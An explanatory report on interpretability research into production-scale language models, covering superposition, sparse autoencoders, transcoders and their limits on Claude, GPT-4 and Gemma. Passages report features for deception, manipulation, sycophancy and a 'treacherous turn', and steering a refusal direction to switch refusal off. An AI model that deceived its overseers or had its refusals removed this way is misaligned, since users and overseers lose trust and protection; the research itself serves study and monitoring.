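# What interpretability tools have revealed about production-scale language models

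## What the tools look at, and which models they have been used on

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that their makers have trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts well. Nobody writes down the rules it follows, and the engineers who trained it usually cannot tell from the weights why it gave one answer and not another. Interpretability is the branch of research that examines what happens inside the network between input and output. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that without interpretability, safety work relies on reading the text a model writes while it reasons, and newer models can do more and more of their reasoning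 without writing any.

### One prompt, step by step

Levine gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table". Software first splits it into tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. This sentence probably has five, one per word. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model that *Qwen-Scope* (2026) examines, each list has 4,096 entries and the stack has 36 layers. The model then converts the final list for the last token, "table", into a probability for every token that could come next. A competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular.

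For that to happen, something about "keys" has to reach the position of "table". The models discussed here are all transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so it can bring the fact that the subject is plural from the list at "keys" to the list at "table". The other part, the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the list by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. A common choice of function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, an introductory essay from Velocity Eleven, describes the MLP's work as lookup,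 transformation and refinement of what a position already holds, but adds that this is only what researchers think happens.

Each part computes a contribution and adds it to the list it reads, so the list at any depth is the running sum of everything earlier layers have put out for that token. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers the model holds at one layer for one token while it runs. Activations change with every word, unlike the weights, which stay the same from prompt to prompt. Our five tokens in Qwen3-8B produce 180 activations in the residual stream alone, or about 737,000 numbers, and an interpretability tool has to turn some of those numbers into a statement a person can understand.

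### Neurons, directions and superposition

Researchers hoped that each neuron would represent one concept, and in image recognition this is partly true. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to neurons in the early layers of one well-known image classifier that respond to curves and little else. The paper reports that such neurons are rare in language models, though some later work disputes this. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

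Mixed responses can have a harmless cause. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores two concepts along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both concepts. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no information is lost, since rotating the axes back separates the concepts. In the residual stream, there is little reason to look at single coordinates, because one could scramble them and adjust the surrounding weights to get a model that behaves identically.

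So researchers look for directions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions for whatever is present:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here h is the activation, each w is a direction, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature's concept is present. The classic evidence comes from lists of numbers that represent single words, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result near "queen". Elhage and colleagues add that linear storage suits how networks work, because most of their arithmetic is linear and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step.

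A space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model that writes code, French and legal advice presumably needs more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store more features than they have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions, which causes features to interfere with one another. Levine illustrates this with five directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart, like the points of a pentagon. When the first two features are both present at strength 1, a reading along the first direction gives 1.31, because the second feature adds 0.31. If the first and third features, which are 144 degrees apart, are present instead, the reading is 0.19.

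Those errors are large because two dimensions leave little room for separate directions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, so one other active feature of equal strength shifts a reading of 1 to about 1.016 or 0.984. Forty-nine such features, some raising the reading and some lowering it, shift it by about 0.11. With four thousand, the error would be as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once, a condition called sparsity. *Qwen-Scope*, for example, looks for 65,536 features in the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen3-8B and lets only 50 or 100 of them be active on a token.

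Elhage and colleagues studied the effect of sparsity in a very small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. For an opposite pair, the network keeps a single number, the first feature minus the second. The sign shows which feature is on, and the scheme fails only when both are on and cancel to zero. If each is on 1% of the time, independently of the other, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. Shi and colleagues calculate that a readout with a ReLU then recovers about 99% of each feature's variation. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features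 become, so a linear test can score poorly on a feature that the network does store.

The toy results may not apply to large models. The toy networks had a handful of dimensions and artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. The weights also don't come with labels for the directions, so researchers have to estimate them from recorded activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the first large study of a Claude model with these methods, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) wrote that if one accepts both hypotheses, the natural next step is to learn a dictionary of directions from the activations.

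### Three claims that are easy to confuse

With a linear probe, a researcher records the activation at "table" over thousands of sentences and looks for a direction along which high values predict a plural subject. Finding one shows that the information is present at that point in the model, but not that any later layer uses it.

To find out, the researcher can use steering, which means adding the plural direction to the activation while the model runs and checking whether "are" becomes more likely relative to "is". Sometimes both tests pick out the same direction. Levine cites work by Arditi and colleagues on several publicly released chat models, where one direction in the residual stream predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal on or off.

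The steering result still leaves most of the answer unexplained, including how the plural got from "keys" to "table", which other features made "is" more likely, and why the model favoured "are" over "were". According to Neuronpedia, a platform that hosts interpretability tools, explaining how a model does something requires describing both its representations and the computations built on them. Attribution graphs are the main attempt to do this. Each is a diagram, for one prompt, of which features raised or lowered which others and the predicted token.

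Shi and colleagues grade the evidence on a six-step scale. The first step requires a method that reads a property from the activation better than a guess made without it. The fifth requires an intervention that changes behaviour through the pathway the researcher claimed. The sixth requires the account to predict correctly what happens under changes that were not used to build it. They also warn that a substitute can preserve a model's behaviour without reproducing its computation. This warning applies directly to attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues draw in *Circuit Tracing* using a replacement model, a copy in which more readable components stand in for the MLPs.

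The distinction matters most for alarming findings. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but cautioned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different. A model needs some representation of deceit even to summarise *Othello*, so finding a deception feature does not show that the model lies.

### Which models, and who can check the results

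"Production-scale" covers two groups of models. The first is models that a company serves to the public. Templeton and colleagues studied the exact version of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized product, that was in service at the time. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reported 16 million features. Ameisen and colleagues developed attribution graphs on an 18-layer model and did preparatory work for applying them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document released with the model, lists several interpretability tools among the methods of its alignment assessment. Anthropic's researchers also used a newer tool before that release, the natural language autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente,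 Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description.

The second group consists of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. The best-studied are Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, which have up to 27 billion parameters and are smaller relatives of Google's flagship commercial models, Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* provides ready-made tools for both, including tools for every layer of Gemma 3. Similar suites exist for Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

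In the table, SAE stands for sparse autoencoder and NLA for natural language autoencoder. An SAE is a small network trained to rebuild an activation from a few active features out of a large set. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates a model component, and an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

| Model | Released | Tool | Who applied it | Can outsiders repeat it? |
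|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | SAE | OpenAI | No. Code and a feature viewer are public, the model's weights are not |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | SAEs, steering | Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic | No |
| Gemma 2 | June 2024 | SAEs, transcoders | Google DeepMind | Yes, with the released tools; their training data is proprietary |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | SAEs, transcoders | The Llama Scope team | Yes, and the training text is public |
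| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | Attribution graphs, NLA | Anthropic | No |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | SAEs, transcoders | Google DeepMind | Yes, as for Gemma 2 |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 2025 and 2026 | SAEs | *Qwen-Scope* | Largely; training data is proprietary |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | NLA | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | SAE features, attribution graphs, activation oracles, NLA | Anthropic | No. NLA training code is public, with trained versions for open models only |

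"Yes" in the last column needs some qualification. Using openly released SAEs, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) independently measured how well 44 of them, for Gemma, Llama and the old GPT-2, rebuilt activations on fresh text. It did the same for six Qwen SAEs, but this was harder because their makers had filtered out unusually large activations without specifying the exact cut-off.

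Retraining a dictionary from scratch is harder than testing one. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the open suites and lists the training data behind both Gemma suites and the Qwen suite as proprietary. It presents its own SAEs for Qwen3, trained on public text. These SAEs are for the instruction-tuned versions, which are closer to what people use. In *Qwen-Scope*, six of the seven models are base versions, which have not had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

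Outsiders studying Claude's internals depend on what Anthropic publishes. In their paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues withheld the model's size, left the units off some plots and used a simplified tokenizer, citing safety and competition. An independent group can check whether the same method behaves similarly on Gemma, but not whether a particular feature in Claude 3 Sonnet does what the paper reports.

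The gap is wider for the newest models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, and ranks it no higher overall than Claude Fable 5. As of early October 2026, none of the three seems to have a public dictionary or a public set of attribution graphs. Both companies still study their models' internals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives about five pages to "white-box analyses of model internals", and OpenAI's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes using SAEs to compare a model before and after a fine-tuning that made it misbehave. But outsiders can't run the tools from written findings alone, so those who want a ready-made dictionary work on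 a model such as Gemma 3 or Qwen3.5.

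## Dictionary learning on Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma

To train a linear probe, a researcher has to name a concept in advance and collect examples of it. Dictionary learning works from unlabelled activations and returns a large set of directions, called features, including some nobody would have thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues also note that one compute-intensive training run yields millions of features, and that finding a relevant one afterwards usually takes only a few well-chosen prompts. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). OpenAI and Google DeepMind also trained SAEs on their own models, and changed the algorithm to fix particular faults.

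### How a sparse autoencoder works

Templeton and colleagues ran ordinary text through Claude 3 Sonnet and recorded the activation at one layer for each token. They multiplied all the activations by the same constant, so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. Without a common scale, the same training settings would have different effects at different layers.

The SAE has two parts. The encoder computes a strength for each feature:

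fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + aᵢ)

Here h is the scaled activation and eᵢ is a list of learned weights of the same length. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and aᵢ is a learned offset called a bias. Because of the ReLU, a feature is active only when the sum comes out positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active features:

ĥ = b + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

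Each w is a feature's direction, and b is a learned constant. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁‖w₁‖ + f₂‖w₂‖ + f₃‖w₃‖ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and is weighted by λ (Templeton and colleagues used 5). The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its direction, ‖w‖. Without this factor, training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

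An example with invented numbers shows how lowering one of the two terms can raise the other. Suppose a model's activations have two dimensions and an average squared length of 50, and the activation at one token is (7, 1). Dividing by 5 gives h = (1.4, 0.2), with a squared length of 2. The dictionary has three features. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, every encoder bias is −0.2, and b is zero.

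| Feature | Direction | Dot product with h | After adding the bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.0 | −1.2 | 0 |

Only feature 1 is active, and the decoder returns 1.2 × (1, 0) = (1.2, 0). Both coordinates are off by 0.2, so the squared error is 0.08. With λ = 0.4, the penalty is 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48 and the loss is 0.56. Setting feature 1 to 1.4 and feature 2 to 0.2 would reduce the error to zero, but the penalty, and so the loss, would rise to 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64. Training therefore settles on the slightly inaccurate reconstruction that uses only one feature.

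The loss doesn't measure whether features are meaningful, and training gives them no labels. To interpret a feature, a researcher has to look at the texts that activate it most strongly and work out what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but they call the loss a proxy and say the true objective is unclear.

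### Three dictionaries for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet

The Sonnet dictionaries cover the residual stream only at the model's midpoint. The team expected to find abstract concepts there, after the model has processed the individual words and before it predicts the next one. The residual stream also has fewer dimensions than the MLP has neurons, so training takes less compute. In addition, several layers can each write part of the same feature, and the residual stream contains the sum of those parts, except for what later layers add.

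The three dictionaries have about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features are active per token on average, and these account for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The dictionaries' training text resembled part of Sonnet's pretraining data. It contained no images and no conversations in Sonnet's chatbot format.

Many of the features were dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as never activating over a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead features was 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Features can stay dead because of the ReLU. If a feature's strength is zero on every input, it has no effect on the loss, so training has no signal to correct it. The largest dictionary has eight times as many features as the middle one but only a little over four times as many live ones (about 12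 million against 2.7 million).

### Testing whether the labels fit

A label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" is a hypothesis about when a feature activates. To test labels at scale, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well they fitted. For each of four features, Opus scored about 1,000 passages on which the feature was active, from 0 (the label is irrelevant throughout) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the highlighted text). The labels nearly always fitted when the features activated strongly, but scores fell at lower strengths. For example, the bridge feature responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transport infrastructure responds weakly to repair instructions about which through-holes to use.

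The team picked those four features because they were easy to interpret, so their scores are weak evidence about the millions of others. A second test used random samples of 100 features from the smallest dictionary and 100 MLP neurons. Opus wrote an explanation of each from example texts, then used it to predict how strongly the feature or neuron would activate on new texts. On average, its predictions were significantly more accurate for features, which also scored higher than neurons on the 0 to 3 scale. Features are therefore easier to label than neurons, but neurons are a weak standard of comparison because many respond to unrelated things, and it remains unclear what share of the labels are right.

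To check whether the SAE had only rediscovered existing neurons, the team compared each feature in a random subset with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of these features, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The team also inspected some of the best-matching neurons by hand and found almost no resemblance in meaning between them and the features.

All of these scores start from texts on which the feature is active, so they can be too high for a label that is too broad. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI paper on GPT-4's features, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe a case from earlier work in which a feature activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "the word stop" scored highly. That explanation has good recall because it covers every case in which the feature activates, but poor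 precision because it also predicts activity in many cases where there is none. Gao and colleagues add that the problem worsens as dictionaries grow, because the features become more specific. Templeton and colleagues made only a few spot checks of whether a feature activates every time its concept comes up, because they could not find an unbiased way to generate text about a concept.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers Google's second set of dictionaries, describes a scoring method that includes passages on which a feature doesn't activate. A language model reads some passages that activate the feature and some that don't, and writes an explanation. It then has to sort a shuffled list of passages into the two kinds. How well this catches overly broad explanations depends on how the non-activating passages are chosen. If they are random, few will contain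 "stop", and the bad explanation will again score well. On the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, features that activate rarely scored somewhat better than those that activate often. McDougall and colleagues also note that researchers still have no agreed measure of a good SAE.

### What the Sonnet features respond to

The bridge feature illustrates what the dictionaries add to a keyword search. The team fed Sonnet the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Vietnamese, after deleting any English in brackets. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language tested. It also activates on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

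A feature in the smallest dictionary responds to errors in computer code. The team first noticed it on a Python function with "right" misspelled as "rihgt". It activated on the same typo in C and Scheme, but not on "turn rihgt" in a set of walking directions, so it does not simply detect misspellings. It also responds to division by zero, a request to repeat a word minus one times, writing past the end of an array, and a program asserting that 1 equals 2. Forcing the feature on makes Sonnet report an error in code that has none, so the evidence for its role is causal as well as correlational. Templeton and colleagues don't claim that it covers all bugs, and suspect that many other features represent other kinds.

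Another feature responds to addition. When a program defines a function called "bar" that adds two numbers, the feature activates on later uses of the name "bar", but not if "bar" multiplies them instead. It activates even when "bar" contains no plus sign and only calls another function that adds. The name itself doesn't indicate what the function does, so Sonnet must have computed that by the middle of the network and stored the result at the position of the name.

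Some features represent intermediate steps of an answer. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They then set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effect represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the researchers changed the prompt to one about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. A list of the most active features would have missed much of this, because the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked. On other prompts, the influential features only restated the input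 or anticipated the output, perhaps because the important steps happened at layers that the dictionary does not cover.

### Feature splitting

The 1-million-feature dictionary contains a feature for San Francisco. In the 4-million dictionary, two narrower features replace it, and in the 34-million dictionary, eleven do. Researchers call this feature splitting. Larger dictionaries also contain new concepts, such as a group of earthquake features that appear at 4 million and 34 million but have no counterpart at 1 million.

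Features whose directions are close together tend to have related meanings. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio are near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. Separate clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and laboratory techniques surround an immunology feature, with legal immunity at the edge.

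Splitting makes it hard to say that a model has a single feature for any concept. The same activations yield one San Francisco feature or eleven, depending on the dictionary size the researcher picked. Someone who monitors a single feature may therefore be tracking only part of a concept. Templeton and colleagues warn that messy splitting could make their results misleading. For example, a different dictionary might group concepts related to dishonesty differently and lead to different conclusions.

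### Features for deception, flattery and bias

The team searched the dictionaries for concepts related to harm and found many features, including ones for insecure code, biological weapons, scam emails, racist abuse, awareness of gender bias in professions, sycophantic praise, manipulation, secrecy, and "biding time" or hiding one's strength. Several are abstract like the bridge feature. For example, a feature for software backdoors also activates on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside.

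The labels sound more alarming than the texts that activate the features. "Treacherous turn" is an AI safety term for a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. The top examples for this feature include a complaint about websites that bring in advertising once they dominate their market and a remark that prosecutors need not keep their word after a confession. The examples for "biding time" include lines of dialogue about waiting for revenge. Templeton and colleagues think the existence of such features is unsurprising and does not show that the model lies. They consider it more informative to ask when the features activate.

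The researchers began by asking Sonnet about itself, with questions such as "What is it like to be you?", and removing features that also respond to a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts and souls, for robots, for an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, and for people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it. The activity of these features has innocent explanations. For example, a model may well use a feature for dangerous AI to tell a user that it is not a dangerous AI. They write that their results do not show that any feature is useful for safety in practice, only that many plausibly could be.

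### GPT-4: a fixed number of features per token

The L1 penalty is meant to switch off unneeded features, but it also reduces the strength of the needed ones. In the tiny example, the accurate strength for feature 1 was 1.4, but the loss was lowest at 1.2. Templeton and colleagues believed that this shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs.

Gao and colleagues removed the penalty, so the loss is the squared error alone. Their encoder calculates all the strengths, keeps the k largest, and sets the rest to zero, a rule called TopK. In the example, with k = 1 and no bias, feature 1 keeps its full strength of 1.4 and the squared error falls from 0.08 to 0.04. TopK also lets researchers choose the number of active features directly, instead of trying values of λ to see how many features each leaves active.

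To measure the shrinkage, Gao and colleagues took trained SAEs, froze the directions and the choice of active features, and searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, these were higher on average than the encoder's strengths, while TopK SAEs showed no such bias. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so TopK must also be better at learning directions or at choosing which features to activate. Another benefit of TopK is that it drops weak activations, which the Sonnet labels fitted worst.

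In the same paper's experiments, up to 90% of a dictionary's features died without countermeasures. To reduce this, the team initialized the encoder weights to match the decoder directions, so that each feature starts out detecting the pattern it writes. They also added a second loss term that trains the most promising dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss, which gives the dead features a training signal. Only 7% of the features in the 16-million-feature GPT-4 dictionary were dead. This leaves about 15 million live features, more than in the Sonnet dictionary, which is twice the size.

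OpenAI trained that dictionary on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. The team wanted a layer late enough to contain many features, but not so late that it was already specialised for predicting the next token. Anthropic chose the middle layer, so comparing the two companies' feature counts does not show which model has more concepts.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether dictionaries contain the concepts one would expect. They assembled 61 labelled datasets, for properties such as sentiment or the language of a text, and checked how well the best single feature predicted each label. For GPT-4, the predictions improved as the SAE trained, although it was not trained on the labels. The dictionary's features also predicted the labels better than single coordinates of the residual stream did.

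OpenAI trained SAEs, with k fixed at 32, on a series of smaller models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training set-up. SAEs on larger models needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. A dictionary size that works for one generation of models will therefore probably be too small for the next.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports that for a large fraction of the GPT-4 features, randomly chosen activations did not yet fit a single meaning, even where the strongest examples did. The SAE also processed text only in pieces of 64 tokens, a few sentences at most, which the paper says might be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

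### Gemma Scope: a threshold for each feature, and every layer

TopK is rigid because it gives every token the same number of features, so a comma gets as many as a technical term with many associations. Google DeepMind used a different rule, JumpReLU, for its Gemma 2 dictionaries. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. It sets the feature's strength to zero below that threshold and leaves it unchanged above. We can see the difference by adding a second token to the tiny dictionary example from before, with an activation of (0.9, 0.8) that needs two features.

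| Rule | Strengths of features 1 and 2 at (1.4, 0.2) | Squared error | Strengths at (0.9, 0.8) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with bias −0.2 | 1.2 and 0 | 0.08 | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.08 |
| TopK with k = 1 | 1.4 and 0 | 0.04 | 0.9 and 0 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.3 | 1.4 and 0 | 0.04 | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0 |

To keep the number of active features low, the loss includes an L0 penalty, which is λ times the number of active features. A feature adds the same penalty at a strength of 1.2 as at 1.4, so the penalty doesn't push the strength down. But the count changes in jumps, and moving a threshold slightly usually leaves the count unchanged. Ordinary training follows slopes, so it can't use this penalty to adjust the thresholds. Training therefore uses an approximate slope near each threshold instead.

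These changes improve reconstruction more than they make features easier to interpret. Google DeepMind had human raters and a language model rate the interpretability of features from JumpReLU SAEs, TopK SAEs and a third design, at three layers of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The scores hardly differed between the designs.

The larger advance in the first *Gemma Scope* is its coverage of layers. The Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries describe one layer each, so they cannot show how a concept develops across layers. *Gemma Scope* has dictionaries for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models, but it covers only three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs and 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Individual dictionaries are much smaller than those for Sonnet and GPT-4,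 ranging from 16,000 to about a million features.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, announced in December 2025, extends full coverage to all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to the technical paper by McDougall and colleagues, each layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features, and four layers of each model also have a million-feature dictionary for the residual stream. The team also added a penalty for features that activate too often. Such features are hard to label, and the first release had a cluster of them. With an aggressive version of the penalty, no feature was active on more than 10% of tokens.

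### Dictionaries for the chat versions

Most of the SAEs in the first *Gemma Scope* were trained on base models. Google DeepMind tested whether such SAEs also work on chat models, using the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The team had the chat version answer 1,024 prompts, then replaced its activations with reconstructions from either an SAE trained on the base model or one trained on the chat model. The damage to the model's predictions was small with the chat SAE and only slightly larger with the base SAE.

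The base SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations less faithfully than the predictions suggested. The team guesses that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its old features, and adds a few new ones that have little effect on the next token. If so, the base SAE misses the features specific to the assistant, which someone studying refusals or flattery would want most.

*Gemma Scope 2* therefore includes a second version of every dictionary for the chat-tuned models. McDougall and colleagues took real user prompts from two public collections, had Gemma 3 answer them, and continued training the base dictionaries on the resulting activations. The earlier chat dictionaries had used ordinary documents wrapped in chat formatting. Because each new dictionary starts from its base counterpart, researchers can compare the two to look for what chat training changed.

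### Matryoshka training

Absorption is a problem related to splitting but harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". Because training favors fewer active features, it can build the information "begins with S" into the snake feature and leave the general feature inactive on "snake". The general feature then looks reliable because its top examples don't show the words it misses. Both problems tend to get worse as dictionaries grow.

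Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, counter this by changing the loss. The designer picks a series of sizes, say 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The first 1,000 features have to rebuild the activation by themselves, then the first 10,000, then all of them, and the loss adds up the errors:

‖h − ĥ₁₀₀₀‖² + ‖h − ĥ₁₀₀₀₀‖² + ‖h − ĥ₁₀₀₀₀₀‖² + sparsity penalty

The first term of the loss includes only the early features, so a specialized feature later in the list cannot represent "snake" in their place. The early features therefore have to stay general, and the later ones can add detail.

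*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared the design with six others on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The Matryoshka design showed significantly less absorption and needed fewer features to represent a word's first letter, a sign of less splitting. It did worse on basic performance. The paper describes this as expected, since the other designs get part of their sparsity from the splitting and absorbing that the nested loss prevents.

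Sources disagree somewhat about how much of the problem remains. Google DeepMind said in its announcement that Matryoshka training detects more useful concepts and fixes certain flaws of the first release. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reviews results from SAEBench, a standard set of tests. It finds that the design is among the best at removing a chosen concept, and that its results hold up or improve as the dictionary grows. But it says some faults persist, and looks for ways to reduce the remaining redundancy. McDougall and colleagues, who used the method throughout, still list "Do Matryoshka SAEs help resolve this?" among their open questions about splitting.

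### From describing a state to describing a step

An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the model got from one activation to the next. Training an SAE at every layer does not solve this by itself. For example, two SAEs can show a "Los Angeles" feature before an MLP and a "California" feature after it without showing that the first produced the second.

Transcoders address this by learning to predict an MLP's output from its input. A transcoder turns the input into a few active features, as an SAE would, and uses those to make the prediction. Training reduces the difference between the prediction and the MLP's actual output. When researchers connect several transcoders and hold the attention patterns fixed, they can calculate the direct effect of one feature on another exactly, using only multiplication and addition. The first *Gemma Scope* had transcoders for only the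 smallest Gemma 2 model, while the second has them for every layer of every model size.

McDougall and colleagues modified transcoders further by adding a separate linear connection from input to output. Part of what an MLP does is nearly linear, and a plain transcoder uses some of its features to reproduce that part. In a skip transcoder, the linear connection handles it, so the features can represent the rest. This improved reconstruction for the same number of active features.

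Cross-layer transcoders, which write to all later layers and are the basis of Anthropic's attribution graphs, are available only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, the release offers crosscoders, a less complete substitute that learns shared features for four layers. The compute needed for a multi-layer dictionary rises steeply with the number of layers, and the team had to start from trained single-layer dictionaries to make even the crosscoders practical.

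### Use by other researchers

The Gemma releases have become a common test bed. According to Google DeepMind, the first release supported work on hallucination, secrets that a model knows but does not reveal, and training safer models, though the announcement gives no results. Much of the outside work, including the study of massive activations, examines the dictionaries themselves. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) investigates instability in sets of SAE features, using *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries for all five model sizes, with two widths and three sparsity levels.

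The Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope suites are similar enough in design to the Gemma dictionaries that researchers can test whether a fault they find in Gemma's also appears in those for another company's model.

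## How much of a model a dictionary captures

The largest Sonnet dictionary has about 12 million live features, but that count doesn't measure how many concepts the dictionary misses. To estimate coverage, researchers measure how accurately a dictionary rebuilds activations and how well the model predicts text when it runs on the rebuilt versions. They also check whether the dictionary has features for known concepts, retrain it to see whether the same features come back, and try the features on practical tasks such as spotting harmful requests. A dictionary can score close to 100% on one of these measures and do poorly on another.

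### Variance explained

The usual starting point is the share of the variance in the activations that the dictionary reproduces:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − m‖²)

As before, h is an activation and ĥ is its reconstruction, while m is the average activation. A dictionary that always returned the average would score 0%, and one that made no errors would score 100%. Templeton and colleagues report that each of their three Sonnet dictionaries explains at least 65% of the variance. This figure covers only one layer of Sonnet, and up to 35% of the variance at that layer remains unexplained.

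Variance explained gives most weight to the large parts of an activation. In the example from the previous section, an SAE rebuilt the activation (1.4, 0.2) as (1.2, 0). The squared error was 0.08, and the activation's squared length was 2. If the average activation is zero and the SAE does equally well on other tokens, it explains 96% of the variance even though it has lost feature 2 completely. If later layers use feature 2 to determine whether the model writes "is" or "are", losing it could make the model write the wrong one.

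Gao and colleagues therefore warn that an SAE with some reconstruction error may fail to capture the features that matter most for behaviour. They also describe a dictionary that would reconstruct activations perfectly but be useless. With unlimited features, it could assign a separate one to every possible activation and never need more than one at a time, but those features would reveal no structure.

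### What the missing part contains

The missing variance would be harmless if it were noise, and Gao and colleagues had some reason to suspect it was. When they fitted a curve to the error of increasingly large dictionaries, the fit improved substantially when the curve could level off above zero, as it would if part of each activation had no structure for the SAE to learn.

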